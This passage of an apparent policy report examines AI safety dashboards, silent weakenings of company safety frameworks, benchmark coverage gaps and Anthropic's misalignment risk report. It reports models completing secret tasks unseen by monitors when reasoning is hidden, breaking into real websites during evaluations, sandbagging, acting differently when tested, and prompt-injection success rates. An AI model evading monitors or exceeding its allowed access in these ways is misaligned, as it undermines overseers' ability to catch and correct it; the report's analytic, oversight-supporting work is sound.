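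Readers are less likely, though, to get a clear account of a weakening than of a strengthening. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The clearest example is Google DeepMind, which across two revisions clearly announced the change for 11 of the 17 commitments it strengthened and for none of the 23 it weakened.

Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says that the company "substantially strengthened" its framework. That description fits version 3.1 well but version 3.0 poorly. Version 3.1 had ten changes that strengthened the framework and six that weakened it, while version 3.0 had seven that strengthened it and 17 that weakened it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, also describes version 3.1 as an improvement, partly because the company raised its security standard for misuse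 risks.

On the lenient measure, the gap almost disappears, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but to be vaguer about the direction when they loosen something. Zhu considers two explanations. The first is that in a large organisation, the people who write the changelog may not know about every edit. That would explain omissions, but not why they are more common for weakenings. The second is that organisations tend to advertise what they add and say less about what they relax. This fits the strict result better, but it doesn't imply that anyone hid anything, because the changelog's writers may simply be more enthusiastic about the new parts.

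### Longer explanations don't help much

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was by far the longest, but it was less complete than some much shorter ones:

| Revision | Length of the account (words) | Items listed | Silent (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 67% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 56% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 57% |
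| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 48% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 291 | 6 | 86% |

Across all eight revisions, the strict rate had a rank correlation of only −0.24 with length, but −0.58 with the number of items listed. Itemised lists may therefore help, but eight revisions are too few to be sure. The strict rate was 61% for itemised accounts and 70% for narrative ones, a gap that Zhu could not distinguish from chance.

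A redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked, shows readers more of what changed. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, and Zhu traced one of them in full. That redline marked all five material changes, two of which would have been silent on the strict measure if Anthropic had published only its changelog and version history. But readers also had to get through several trivial edits, and Anthropic never stated the direction of two of the five changes.

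Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes. It clearly announced that it had dropped the pause commitment, but did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. The silent revision rate weights these two changes equally, although the first is much more important.

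### How reliable are these figures?

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and most of the checks. Zhu, who had also written the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disagreements. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on the three codes was 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

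Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The boundary between partial announcements and silence has also moved. The lenient rate was 53% in an earlier round of coding and fell to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate therefore seems safer to quote, though it could still shift by several points because agreement was weak.

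*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a human reader's outside analysis of OpenAI's framework, offers some support. It warns that the changelog is incomplete and that readers shouldn't rely on it. Zhu published the coding sheet along with the old documents, so someone else can now recode the changes by hand.

Even a perfectly coded change would not show what a company does internally. Stelling and colleagues make this point in a later version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), their study grading companies' safety frameworks. A company may improve its internal process while simplifying the public document, or the reverse. Without a stated reason for each edit, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment.

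### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 requires large developers to update their frameworks at least once a year or whenever they make a "material modification", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). After a material modification, a developer has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. Zhu points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

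Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. For each update, they must write a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office the update within five business days.

Neither regime requires a list of every change. Microsoft halved the frequency of its discussions about improvements and explained the new schedule as a way "to align with regulatory obligations". A reader could easily assume from that explanation that the company had started holding the discussions more often.

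Zhu proposes that developers should have to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy this duty, but Anthropic's redline did not indicate the direction of every change. A short list alongside the redline would fix this and add little work, since a company that has to justify its changes presumably already knows what they are.

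The study covers too few revisions to show whether existing law has helped or hurt. The strict rate was 60% for three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for five afterwards.

A developer may also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which it says covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding mitigations. If Gallagher is right that only the framework is legally binding, Anthropic could weaken the Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering the duty to justify the change. Anthropic does publish a changelog for the framework, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its hosting site, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

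### The AI Policy Watchtower

The Midas Project logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, on a public dashboard called the AI Policy Watchtower. The dashboard was online in September 2026, when Zhu consulted it. The Midas Project also publishes analyses of individual cases and records what it considers violations, but unlike Zhu, it doesn't calculate a rate of silent changes.

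A company can reinterpret a promise without editing it. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework should then have required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. Comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed this dispute, because the text had not changed.

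Gallagher's article argues for stronger rules, so readers should compare its accusations with the companies' documents and replies. The log is still a useful place to start, especially for companies such as xAI that publish no account of their revisions.

### When test results go out of date

A company can also change a product after someone has tested it. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance, so The Midas Project asked whether the company had published any.

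Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done more safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on an entirely new model. That is plausible, though more thinking time could also explain some of the higher score. A dashboard with a safety result for "Gemini 3 Deep Think" would have needed to show whether the test came before or after the update.

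Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by repeating the same test. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues. They applied it to OpenAI and DeepSeek models and to OpenAI's moderation service, and found that it could detect policy changes, including some the companies had not announced.

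Suppose a dashboard sends a model the same 200 harmful requests every month, and refusals drop from 194 to 186 because the model now answers ten requests it used to refuse and refuses two it used to answer. If the model hadn't changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the drop is probably real. But a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every month for a year, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²), so the tester should repeat the run before reporting a change.

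Scores can also change when the tester corrects the benchmark and the model stays the same. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 requests labelled as harmful, and the tester then finds that 16 of the requests were harmless. If the model refused four of those 16, removing them raises its score from 80% to about 90% (76 out of 84). Without a note explaining the correction, it would look as though the developer had made the model safer. A withdrawn benchmark also needs a note, as SWE-bench Verified did after OpenAI's audit found faulty tests.

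Publishers sometimes stop updating a page or update it too rarely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 developers. In June 2026, the page still listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic had reached version 3.3. But METR had labelled the page as a December 2025 edition, so a careful reader could tell it might be out of date.

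### What a dashboard should keep

Readers need four kinds of record to follow changes over time:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Dated copies of the dashboard and the documents behind it | Readers can see what a company or tester said on a particular day |
| Version identifiers for the model, safeguards, benchmark and scoring rule | Readers can tell whether the product changed or the test did |
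| The old score, the new score and the reason for each rescoring | A correction doesn't look like an improvement or a decline |
| The date of the last check, separate from the date of the last change | Readers can tell whether nothing has changed or nobody has looked |

Readers need saved copies as well as version numbers to tell when a company has changed a document. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without a new version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta made two material changes to a document that was still called version 1.1. One of them narrowed the framework so it no longer covered models that match the most advanced ones without surpassing them.

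Announcements can change too. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework in September 2025. Google DeepMind later marked the page as updated on 17 April 2026, the day it published version 3.1. A reader who wants to know exactly what the company announced in September needs a copy from before that update.

Zhu's own archive is a good example to follow. It stores a hash of each retrieved file, keeps the old version when a developer replaces a document, and has a public file for recording corrections with the date and reason. Researchers who grade frameworks should also state which version they graded, and grade the framework again when the company revises it.

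### Testing two dashboards

Two public policy collections, ConductAtlas and AGORA, have some of these records. ConductAtlas is the policy tracker that also follows OpenAI's safety page, and AGORA is a collection of AI laws and policies run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University.

| Record | ConductAtlas | AGORA |
|---|---|---|
| Dated copies | Copies timed to the minute, each with a hash | Plain-text copies, including some of superseded policies |
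| Version identifiers | Its own number for every copy | The company's version name in the title |
| Reasons for changes | A summary of each edit and a severity rating, but not necessarily the company's reason | A separate record for each policy, with a summary |
| Date of last check | A "last updated" date, which is easy to confuse with the date of the last check | The main dates are those of the policy itself |

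ConductAtlas has the better system for proving what a page contained. But in July 2026, its entry for Google DeepMind showed no changes over the previous 12 months, even though the company had published versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its policy during that period. ConductAtlas may have started monitoring the policy after April. If so, it could accurately have reported "no changes since we began checking in May", but a zero for the whole year suggests that the policy was stable.

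ConductAtlas also records trivial changes. On 6 July, it logged a new version of an OpenAI framework because the title line had disappeared and the word "Loading..." had appeared. It correctly rated the edit as low severity, but readers who receive many alerts like this may miss an important one.

AGORA is more useful for finding old policies, such as the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its editors label summaries that a second editor has not yet reviewed, and they warn that their unofficial copies may omit footnotes and tables. In a footnote to the second version of the framework, for example, OpenAI said that some models derived from less capable ones would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu coded this as a silent weakening, and a reader comparing copies without footnotes would miss it. AGORA links to the official source, but readers also need a saved copy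 of the original file.

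## What do dashboards miss in the assessments they summarise?

A dashboard has room for very little of what a company writes in a safety assessment. For example, the best-known conclusion of Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 can be stated in one word.

### From 186 pages to one cell

Anthropic periodically publishes Risk Reports that assess catastrophic risks from its models. Most of the press picked up the conclusion about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The worry is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make serious harm more likely later. Sloppy code and honest mistakes don't count as tampering.

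In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this kind of risk very low, though not negligible, for the models in use that summer. Anthropic again rated it "very low" in February 2026, then raised the rating to "low" in August.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, is a useful guide to the argument. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, including planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the total risk into parts:

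R = R_listed + R_other + R_engineered

R_listed is the risk from misalignment that nobody intended and that causes harm in one of the eight ways. R_other is the risk from unintended misalignment that causes harm in some other way. R_engineered is the risk from misalignment that a person or another model put there on purpose. Anthropic splits R_listed again by kind of misalignment and multiplies three quantities for each kind:

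R_kind = p × h × u

Here p is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent. The ratings are words, not numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (p) | Harm (h) | Share not prevented (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
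| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with probability) | Low |

Most of these ratings also depend on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on. In tests, models have been bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they do. If the claim is true, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims fail if this one is false.

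Anthropic also admits that a model deliberately working below its ability is hard to catch, and that when it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company was less confident that severe misalignment would arise only in models deliberately trained to have it.

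None of this explains why the rating went up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It raised the rating anyway because recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

In the critique *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's own ratings already ruled out a total risk of "very low". Anthropic rates R_engineered as low, and a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the total would be at least low even without the incidents.

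A dashboard would probably show the conclusion like this:

| Company | Risk of catastrophic misalignment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Low ▲ (previously very low) |

The cell is accurate, but a reader would reasonably assume that Anthropic's newer models had behaved worse in its tests. These are some of the things the reader would not learn:

| Missing from the cell | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The reason for the change | Anthropic gave increased uncertainty as the reason and thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating |
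| The models and dates | The assessment covers Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 up to 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5 |
| The definition of the risk | It excludes harm that a model causes by accident |
| The claim that supports most of the others | If models can evade oversight, much of the argument fails |
| Disagreement | Senior staff argued both for and against raising the rating |
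| Withheld evidence | Anthropic redacted one incident in full |

The last two come from a review by Mythos 5, which Anthropic had check the draft against internal messages, documents and code. The review also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. Mythos 5 is hardly an independent reviewer, since Anthropic made it, but someone who read only the dashboard cell would not know that these objections existed.

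A dashboard would show no change in the rating for automated AI research, which stayed at "low". But rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review for cybersecurity readers, found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating because its best tests had saturated.

A trend line could also mislead if the definition of a threat changes between reports. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) titled its first autonomy threat model "Sabotage". By August the title was "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anyone who plots the two ratings together should first check whether the definition changed too.

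Short summaries sometimes also add claims that the assessment doesn't make. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says Anthropic won't release Model 2 because of concern about misalignment and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz read the full report and still had to guess the reason. He thinks Model 2 could be too dangerous to release, or simply specialised for internal work. The entry's title also suggests that Anthropic raised a cybersecurity rating, but the report's threat models don't include cyber-attacks.

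### Risks that common benchmarks barely cover

Dashboards built from test results may have no results to summarise for some risks. The EU's code of practice lists capabilities and propensities that developers should consider when they assess systemic risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in widely used benchmarks test each one.

They first looked through technical reports and model cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They left out those that measure only skills such as coding or mathematics, chose five of the rest, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

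Experts then labelled 597 of the questions with any of 13 capabilities and nine propensities that each one tested. Prandi and colleagues tried three language models on the same sample and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). Gemini labelled the full set. A question could have several labels or none:

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
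|---|---|
| Making up facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 |
| CBRN capability | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the code's four systemic risks. Harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, compared with 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is high almost entirely because they counted made-up facts and bias as components of manipulation. Only 0.3% of the questions directly test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone.

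The CBRN figure is also doubtful. More than half of it comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini labelled about three-quarters of the questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It gave the labels for made-up facts and unreliable performance to almost exactly the same number. This looks more like a product of how Gemini labels questions than of what a difficult academic exam tests. The experts had labelled only 30 questions from this benchmark.

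The total may be inflated too. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark whose test has about 14,000, so they appear to have included its training material. This affects the percentages but not the main finding, because removing questions can't increase the count of 17.

A bigger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. General knowledge exams weren't designed to test whether a model can evade oversight. Prandi and colleagues list SecureBio's tests among those that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but did not include them in their six benchmarks. The zeros they report therefore show, as they conclude, that these common benchmarks are inadequate by themselves for assessing systemic risk, but not that nobody was testing for loss of control.

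The Systemic Risk Index uses benchmarks that are much closer to the four risks, but its only scored test for loss of control is the set of multiple-choice questions about power and survival. A model could answer them all well and still be able to copy itself to another computer, so Anthropic's B+ for loss of control doesn't measure that ability.

### When a test's name is misleading

Question counts can also mislead if the questions don't test what their labels suggest. Prandi and colleagues found 813 questions on misalignment with human intent, but most of them came from philosophy exams and asked about ethical theories. A model that correctly answers a question about Kant's view of lying may still give deceptive answers elsewhere. Similarly, most of the 9,502 questions on processing images, sound and other media contained only text, such as geometry problems that describe a diagram in words.

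Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. If they don't, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and common sense. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale and combined them into one capability score for each model:

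c = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

Each b is the model's standardised score on one benchmark. Principal component analysis sets the weights (w) so that the combined score captures as much of the variation between models as possible, which here was about 71%. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark.

MT-Bench, then used as a test of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of 0.62. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these two supposed measures of alignment were about as closely tied to capability as the capability benchmarks were to each other. MT-Bench also had a correlation of 0.80 with the amount of compute used to train the models.

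These results are dated. The models included Llama 3 and other systems from 2024 or earlier, and few people would call Chatbot Arena a safety test today. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. An improvement can still be real when the correlation is high, because a more capable model may cause fewer accidents. But that model may also be more dangerous if someone uses it to cause harm.

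The check is still useful for dashboards. Suppose a developer's new model scores 80 on a safety test and its old one scored 70. If other companies' models of similar capability to the new one typically score 79, the developer has little reason to claim that its safety work produced the increase. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. The Systemic Risk Index already has safety and capability scores for its models, so it could show this correlation next to each test.

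Capability measures can also differ on how much a new model has improved. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 is about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with wide error bars. Mowshowitz estimates that this is roughly a month of normal progress. But he reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A dashboard that showed only one capability figure could make the new model look like a minor update or a substantial one, depending on which figure it showed.

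### The tested model and the one people use

Even a good test may cover a different set-up from the one a customer buys. Anthropic says that most of the agent tests in its summary of Claude Haiku 5.5 measure the model without the safeguards in its products. The products may therefore be safer than the model's scores indicate.

A customer may also face much more risk than the overall figure implies, depending on how they use the model. Overall, attackers using hidden instructions succeeded against Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases. The rate was 0.2% for coding and 4.0% for using software tools, but 24.4%, more than three times the overall rate, when the model operated a computer through its screen.

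Safeguards that work in a test may not be running everywhere the model is used. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging, so nobody at Anthropic was reviewing this traffic.

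When Anthropic found the problem, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the problem is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it also thinks there are more likely to be similar problems it doesn't know about.

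An outside evaluator could have attacked the filters on Anthropic's public service every day that year without discovering any of this, because even correct results for that service would not have applied to the feedback platforms.

Models may also behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic argues that this ability only partly undermines its alignment tests, which it has designed and stress-tested with the problem in mind. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them most if the model is dangerously misaligned. Such a model, unlike a well-behaved one, has a reason to act differently when it recognises a test, so a reassuring score from it is weaker evidence of safety.

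### Security, staff and internal decisions

The failure on the feedback platforms was mostly organisational. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop someone who wanted help with a known weapon. Anthropic's February assessment hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, although the models hadn't changed.

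In a separate security incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic did not notice until an outsider tipped it off, and then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Both the failure to notice and the speed of the response are relevant to safety, but neither would appear in a benchmark score.

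Public test dashboards also cover internal use poorly. In July, Anthropic's staff were using Model 2, then the company's most capable model, but outsiders couldn't test it and the company hadn't put it through its full set of pre-release tests. Most dashboards would have no row for it. Dashboards usually list only released models, so they also miss decisions to delay or withhold one.

A dashboard that records organisational safeguards as yes or no can hide important details. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Mythos Preview, came out on 7 April. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A cell for "Has the company red-teamed its monitoring?" would have contained "yes" both before and after the correction.

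Report cards are better suited to this subject, although most of what they can grade is documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises many commitments as too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. A grader in February could not have learned that the filters were off by reading a commitment to filter dangerous requests, however precise it was.

### Why readers still need a summary

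Defenders of dashboards can fairly reply that hardly anyone will read the full documents. If each of the nine companies in the Systemic Risk Index published 186 pages every six months, a reader would have nearly 1,700 pages to read each time. Even Mowshowitz, who writes about such documents regularly, found this one hard to get through. Without a short summary, most people would have only rumours or no information at all.

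But a summary can be short and still include the reason for a rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) put the old rating, the new one and the incidents into one sentence. Anthropic does the same on its Transparency Hub and in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A dashboard could fit the following into a slightly larger cell:

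Anthropic's self-assessed rating is low, up from very low in February, and the company cites uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The assessment covers Mythos 5 and Model 2 up to 15 July 2026.

GovAI values the transparency that the Risk Reports add, but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

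### Showing the empty cells

The simplest way to reveal poor coverage is to include a row for every important risk, even if most of the cells are empty. For example, the Systemic Risk Index could have a row for the ability to evade oversight, which would probably be blank for all nine companies. This would help readers, because participants in the dashboard's survey were less confident about the limits of the scores than about their meaning.

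Missing results can also distort a comparison. Anthropic's chart of attacks with hidden instructions includes Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, but these models weren't tested on the tasks where Haiku 5.5 did worst, which involve operating a computer through its screen. Without those tasks, Haiku's 7.1% would fall to somewhere between 0.2% and 4.0%, depending on how many attacks of each remaining type there were. The fairest comparison would use only the tasks that every model attempted and leave the rest blank.

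An empty cell needs a label, because it could mean that nobody has run the test, that the developer has kept the result private, or that the test doesn't apply to the model. Empty cells may also encourage people to fill them with whatever is available. Filling a misalignment row with philosophy questions would be worse than leaving it blank, because readers would think someone had measured misalignment.

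### Linking scores to arguments

A dashboard could also show which claim each result supports. Anthropic's August argument makes this possible because it has separate claims. The example below uses results for Opus 5.5, a later model than the report covers, so it shows how the links would work and doesn't update the August rating:

| Evidence | Claim it bears on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors almost always caught Opus 5.5 attempting a secret task when they could read its reasoning | Anthropic would catch harmful actions | Supports the claim where monitors can read the reasoning |
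| Opus 5.5 completed 49% of secret tasks when its reasoning was hidden | Anthropic would catch harmful actions | Weakens the claim where they can't |
| Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its models only in a later review | Anthropic would catch harmful actions | Weakens the claim |

The third row gives Mowshowitz's main objection to Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring. Anthropic's models had hacked real websites during cybersecurity evaluations, and the company didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past records.

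Arguments have weaknesses that scores don't. Two people who run the same benchmark should get similar numbers, but they might disagree about whether eight routes to catastrophe are enough. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic too often identifies the clearest form of a danger, shows that this form is unlikely, and concludes that the whole danger is unlikely. The LessWrong post is more favourable but still calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy".

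A dashboard that presents an assessment as a tidy diagram of claims and evidence might make readers think the argument is more rigorous than its authors believe it is. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about an earlier 60-page assessment of Claude Opus 4, a speaker from Anthropic explains that the company uses the term "risk report" because in other fields a "safety case" often implies rigorous methods based on decades of experience and failure statistics, which AI developers don't have.

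I would therefore be wrong to treat the argument as a replacement for the score.

Linking scores to the claims in a company's argument is still useful, because critics can then challenge a particular claim and readers can see which scores matter to it. But this only works for companies that publish their argument.

### Showing incidents beside test results

Anthropic raised its rating because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, although its formal argument had hardly changed. This is a good reason for dashboards to show incidents alongside test results. Someone checking a model's refusal rate could then see that the same developer's models had broken into real websites, or that the developer's filters had been off for eleven months on one of its platforms.

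A company may have more incidents on record simply because it looked harder. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. If a rival had the same underlying rate but reviewed only 1,000 runs, it would have about a 2% chance of finding any. The rival would almost certainly look safer on a dashboard that showed only the number of incidents. The Next Web found that no other developer had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards.

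Each entry should therefore state how many runs the company searched and describe them. Anthropic's figures are incomplete on this point. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a follow-up letter to the company that it had not fully explained which models, dates and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. The letter also asked whether Anthropic could confirm there had been no other incidents.

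Some incidents will remain confidential, and outsiders may need a company's transcripts to establish what happened, as METR did with the attack on Hugging Face. A dashboard can still record that an incident exists. Anthropic redacted one incident in full, and Mythos 5 argued in its review that the company could have published a version without the sensitive details. Until it does, a dashboard could list "one incident relevant to alignment, details withheld by Anthropic", so that readers at least know the evidence on the page is incomplete.

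## Do dashboards inform their readers and change what companies do?

Dashboards can show incidents, empty cells and the reasons for a rating, but almost no one has studied whether readers interpret them correctly, though Emmerson and colleagues did ask some readers about the Systemic Risk Index.

They recruited 21 volunteers by convenience sampling, which means taking people who are easy to reach. The volunteers explored the dashboard freely, with no set task, and then rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. This table shows how many gave a 4 or 5 to eight of the statements, which are shortened here:

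| Statement | Agreed (out of 21) |
|---|---|
| I know whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 |
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell a worst-case result from an average | 17 |
| I can easily find the source, method and limitations behind a score | 15 |
| I understand how worst-case or average scoring can change what a ranking means | 14 |
| I can tell a missing measurement from a poor result | 12 |
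| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't establish that a company is "safe" | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

Twice as many people felt they understood what the score means as felt they understood what it doesn't mean. Even with 21 people, that gap is probably not due to chance, because the 95% intervals don't overlap (77% to 99% for what it means, 28% to 68% for what it doesn't). But people AI researchers can easily reach may know more about AI than most journalists or buyers, so the general public could do worse on both.

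The bigger problem is that the study measured only how well people thought they understood the dashboard, as Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who wrongly believed that Anthropic's 73.5 was an average could honestly have given every statement a 5. Some of the 11 people who did not claim to understand the score's limits may even have been better informed than the rest, because they had noticed a gap in their knowledge.

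### A test with right and wrong answers

To measure real understanding, researchers would have to ask questions that people can get wrong. These would work for the Systemic Risk Index:

| Question | Correct answer | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic's grade cover Claude Opus 5? | No | Applying a company's grade to a model nobody tested |
| Is 73.5 Anthropic's average result? | No, it is a worst-case score | Misreading how the researchers combined the results |
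| Has a regulator approved a company with an A? | No | Treating a grade as a certificate |
| A company has no result for one risk. Did it do badly? | Impossible to tell | Reading an empty cell as a failure |
| Whose models refuse fewer legitimate security questions, Anthropic's or Mistral's? | Mistral's | Assuming that the company with the better grade is better at everything |

Researchers could randomly assign people to see the current dashboard, a version with the main limitations printed beside each grade, or a plain table of test results. Everyone would answer questions with the page open and say how confident they were in each answer. If people were right only 60% of the time when they felt 90% sure, the page would be making them overconfident. The researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% correct answers.

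They should also give people a realistic decision to make, such as choosing a model for a hospital's help desk, and contact them again a few weeks later. By then, many will probably remember little beyond the letter grade.

### A warning on the cover

Financial regulators have had longer to think about how people misuse dashboards. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system, publishes a dashboard with eight groups of indicators, covering subjects such as household debt, bank profits and house prices. On the cover of the June edition, the ESRB (2026) states that the dashboard is "not an early-warning system" and that users may not rely on it for "any mechanical form of inference".

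One indicator crossing a threshold does not necessarily mean that a crisis is coming. The ESRB includes composite measures of financial stress, but it places them beside dozens of other charts and doesn't give the financial system an overall grade. It also warns that it has not verified the data from clearing houses, and that differences between clearing houses may reflect their business models.

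AI dashboards could copy both warnings. A buyer who rules out every company below a B is making this kind of mechanical inference, which letter grades make easy. But the ESRB writes mostly for specialists, and readers may ignore a warning on the cover. The experiment above could test whether people make fewer mistakes when the page includes such a warning.

### Did the Transparency Index make companies more open?

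Dashboards might also influence companies directly, even if most of the public never looks at them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best place to look for this effect, because it has had three editions and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) says that one of its aims is to encourage developers to share more information.

| Edition | Average score | Source of the information | Indicators |
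|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | The researchers searched public documents | The original 100 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 developers submitted reports | The same 100 |
| December 2025 | 40.7 | Seven developers submitted reports, and the researchers compiled six more | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted and 55 new |

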